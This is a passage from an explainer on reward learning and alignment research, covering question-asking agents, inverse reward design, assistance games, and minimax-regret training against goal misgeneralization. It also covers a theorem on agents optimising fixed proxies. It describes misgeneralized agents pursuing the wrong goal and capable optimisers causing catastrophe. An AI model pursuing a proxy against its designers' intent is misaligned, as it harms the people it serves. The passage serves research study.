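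Asking a simpler question gives most of this benefit. If the robot asks only "Do you mind the vase?" and the user answers truthfully, the robot can take C after a yes, for an average score of -1.75, and D after a no, for a score of -1. That question is worth about 0.55, so a second question could add at most 0.15.

The value of asking depends on the room and on what the user has already shown. In scene 1, full knowledge would be worth only 0.09, because B is best under all three rivals. In scene 2, the value of full knowledge falls from 0.70 to 0.21 once the user has shown path D. The value also grows with the number of trips the answer applies to. If the robot will make the same trip ten times, an answer worth 0.70 on one trip is worth 7 points in total, and the user only has to give it once. An agent will therefore ask too little if it counts only the next trip. If it counts every room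 it might ever enter, it can nearly always find a reason to interrupt, and it has to guess how much the interruptions annoy the user.

False confidence is harder to deal with, because the agent calculates the value of a question from the same posterior, which may be wrong. The earlier robot that couldn't detect laptops, for example, became 99.7% sure that its user minded the vase. In scene 2, path C is optimal under both goals the robot considers, "vase" and the proxy, so it calculates that asking a question has zero value. It carries the mug past the laptop, and its user loses three points.

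### Picking the most informative question

*Active Inverse Reward Design* describes an agent that chooses which questions to ask the designer. The agent shows the designer a short list of reward functions and asks which would work best in the training environment. It then applies the inverse reward design update to the answer. The designer can answer by looking at the behaviour each reward produces, without judging the weights.

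In the paper's example, Alice is setting up an agent that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the agent correctly picks the $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. From her finished reward, the agent can infer only that the $7 flight is best. To learn more, it offers her two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but choosing the second reward shows the agent that she minds flying overnight.

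The agent picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

information = H(answer | evidence so far) − average of H(answer | r)

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy. The first term measures the agent's uncertainty about the user's answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the intended reward r were known, averaged over the candidate rewards. Subtracting the second term removes uncertainty that comes only from noise in the user's answers.

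Suppose the mug robot offers its designer the "laptop" and "vase" weights, with β = 1. In scene 2 these lead to paths D and C, and the question provides about 0.44 bits of information. In scene 1 both lead to path B, so the designer picks at random. The robot can't predict the answer in either scene, so the first term is 1 bit in both. In scene 1 the second term is also 1 bit, so the question provides no information. Offering "laptop" and "both" in scene 2 would provide only 0.21 bits.

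The experiments used simulated designers, who answered 20 questions about one training environment. The agent then planned for its average reward in 100 new environments. In one domain it chose among 100 flights, each described by 20 features. In the other it crossed a grid containing 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. Questions with short lists of rewards, even randomly chosen ones, led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. A long list was better for the first question, but once the agent knew the best behaviour in training, repeating the full list added little. Choosing questions by their information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random. Building the list one reward at a time worked as well as searching 10,000 random lists.

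The simulated designers made errors of exactly the kind and frequency the agent assumed, and the paper leaves tests with real designers to future work. A feature missing from the training environment also stays unknown, as in ordinary inverse reward design. In one experiment, the true reward included interactions between features. An agent that wrongly assumed a weighted sum of features became confident about the reward but still had high regret in the new environments. When the agent allowed for interactions, it could learn them from questions about plain weighted sums.

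A question can provide information without being worth asking. If the robot would avoid the laptop in a room anyway, learning the size of the laptop penalty won't change what it does there. The agent can avoid such questions by choosing questions according to how much it expects the answers to increase reward, but it then has to plan for every possible answer.

### Learning while acting

In the methods so far, the robot learns first and acts afterwards. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning and acting as parts of one game. The human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. From the start, the robot aims to get as much reward for the human as it can, so it has a reason to learn what the human wants without being given learning as a separate goal. It also doesn't adopt the human's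 wishes as its own. If it sees that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to make coffee for them, not to want coffee itself.

Researchers now usually call such games assistance games. Shah and co-workers compared them with reward learning in 2020 and argued that an agent can do better if it doesn't have to finish learning before it acts. For example, suppose the mug robot's three paths in scene 2 share their first stretch, and the user is out of the room when the robot is ready to leave. An agent that must settle on a reward first can either wait or commit to E. An agent that expects to keep learning can set off at once and ask at the fork. If the user is back by then, its expected score is -1.30 minus the penalty for asking. If not, it takes E and has lost nothing. If somebody has moved the vase and the laptop away in the meantime, it doesn't need to ask.

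An agent that expects to learn more about the reward later also has a reason to keep its options open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a simple case in which the agent learns nothing about the reward until some later time, then learns all of it. Until then, the best behaviour balances expected reward against the ability to do well under whichever reward turns out to be correct. A robot would therefore tend to avoid breaking the vase even if it thought the user probably didn't care about it.

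### Why a user might demonstrate differently

A person who knows the robot is learning can gain by giving up some reward now to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, but the robot doesn't know θ.

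If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples. Making two staples is worth 1.02, and making one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will conclude that θ is below 0.5, probably well below, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's production. Under the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, while someone who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

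Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that an expert demonstration isn't always the best response to a robot that expects one. They then tested this on a simulated grid with 500 randomly chosen rewards. One simulated teacher collected as much reward as possible, while the other also tried to show the robot the features it would expect to see under the true reward. In one case, the first teacher went to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while the second visited both good areas. Across the experiment, the second teacher left the robot with lower regret and a more accurate estimate of the reward. This worked best when the robot expected the teacher to be moderately reliable. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and one that expected perfection couldn't distinguish between the many rewards that predicted the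 same path.

Real users may not teach well, and may not know what they want well enough to teach it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the human knows the reward. The robot helps someone who is still learning by trial and error which of several options they like, so an early choice may only be an experiment.

### What assistance demands

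The robot has to interpret each action in light of everything the user might have done instead. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's new belief depends on the user's whole policy as well as the action it saw. For example, path E in scene 2 means something different from a pedagogic user than from a literal one. The best pair of policies depends on the user and the robot having agreed on these meanings beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program the user to keep to such an agreement, and leave the problem of reaching one to later work.

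Planning is also hard. In general, finding the best policies for two cooperating agents who each know different things takes time that grows doubly exponentially. An assistance game is easier because the reward is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a single planner can solve it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision process in which part of the state is hidden. But that planner has to choose what the human would do under every candidate reward. With three paths and four candidate rewards, there are already 3⁴ = 81 possible plans for a single choice by the human.

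Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues remove this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information (*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). Their method also works for humans who aren't perfectly rational. In the larger problems it could solve, the simulated humans taught the robot, and the robot did better by recognising that they were teaching.

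*AssistanceZero* (2025) tries to scale this up with deep learning, using an assistant that helps someone build a structure without knowing which structure they have in mind. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this task, probably because the shared reward depends partly on what the human does and so gives the assistant a very noisy signal about its own actions. *AssistanceZero* instead extends AlphaZero, a method that plans by searching through possible futures, to cases where the agent can't see the reward. The search uses a model of the human trained to imitate people, so any errors in that model affect the assistant's plans.

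In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistants that learn over many rounds, where the human's preference can change each round. They measure how far the human and assistant fall short of the best joint policies they could have chosen in hindsight. They also prove fundamental limits in what they call the adaptive setting. The term usually means that later preferences can respond to earlier events, as many real users' preferences seem to do.

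### Training where the goals come apart

A designer can put the agent in situations where the possible goals require different behaviour, instead of asking about the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses regret to find such situations during training. Its method calculates regret under a known, correct reward, whereas the mug table compares four candidates.

The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent could pursue the wrong goal there perfectly and still do badly on the right one. For example, a mouse that has learned to run to the top left corner of a maze does well only when the cheese is there. The paper proves that if just 1% of levels put the cheese elsewhere, training that gets within 1% of the best possible average reward can still produce a mouse that always runs to the corner. If an adversary instead chooses the levels with the highest regret,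 it will pick those where the cheese has moved, so the mouse has to learn to go to the cheese. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible is then within ε of optimal on any mixture of those levels it meets later.

The experiments used three kinds of maze. In one the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful, while distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also included runs with no distinguishing levels and runs with only distinguishing levels.

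Training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. Every version of regret-based training produced the right goal in the corner maze at 1%, and some did at lower shares. The strongest version, which could edit levels and was given the best possible score on each, was robust at every positive share tested.

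An adversary that doesn't know the best possible score on a level has to estimate regret from the best score the agent has achieved there. In the key maze, the agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret on them. The version that could edit levels then did worse than random training. The adversary also can't repeat levels that distinguish between the possible goals unless such levels appear or its edits happen to create them.

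This method can't repair the mug robot's proxy, because it needs a reliable reward on the levels where the goals call for different behavior. Under the path-length proxy, C and D have no regret in scene 2, so the adversary would not detect a problem with either. The idea of choosing a room that distinguishes between the goals, as scene 2 did, still applies.

### If the objective is fixed in advance

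An agent that settles on one reward and optimises it as hard as possible could cause a catastrophe. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers consequentialist objectives, which score only the outcome and not how the agent brought it about. It gives conditions under which a capable agent pursuing such an objective will cause a catastrophe unless the designer has supplied an enormous amount of information.

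The paper measures catastrophe against two baselines. One is the value of acting with no information about the world or the designer's wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other is the value of competently optimising an arbitrary reward, which is much worse, because the agent rearranges the world to suit a goal unrelated to anyone's wishes. A catastrophe is any result below a safety threshold V between the two. To reach V, the proxy must satisfy

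information in the proxy about the true reward ≥ (1/p) · KL(V ‖ v)

Here v is the average true reward from optimising the best arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. KL measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability V differs from one that lands heads with probability v. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the highest of these averages. A small p makes the bound large because the agent probably can't achieve the designer's favourite outcome, so the proxy also has to identify many safe alternatives.

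Suppose V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. The result is alarming only if the quantities are far more extreme, as the paper argues they are for a coding agent that runs software over a long period. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient list of alternatives might contain millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are rough illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

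The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The agent must know its environment and optimize the proxy exactly. The designer must have fixed the proxy in advance, without tuning it to that environment. The true reward must be independent of what is attainable. Most importantly, the rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, so learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the others. The mug example violates this last assumption because three weights determine the score of every path. A second theorem allows outcomes within a group to share a reward, but the groups must still be independent of each other. People's preferences surely have more structure than that, but it is unclear whether they have enough to avoid the problem.

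A third, more hopeful theorem shows that, under a mild condition, some proxy will improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent stays close enough to that behaviour, however little information the designer can convey. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the proxy or the right limit on the agent. The paper also suggests letting the agent keep updating its objective through feedback and questions, as an assistance agent does. The paper's bound doesn't cover that case, and when such learning would prevent a catastrophe remains an open question.
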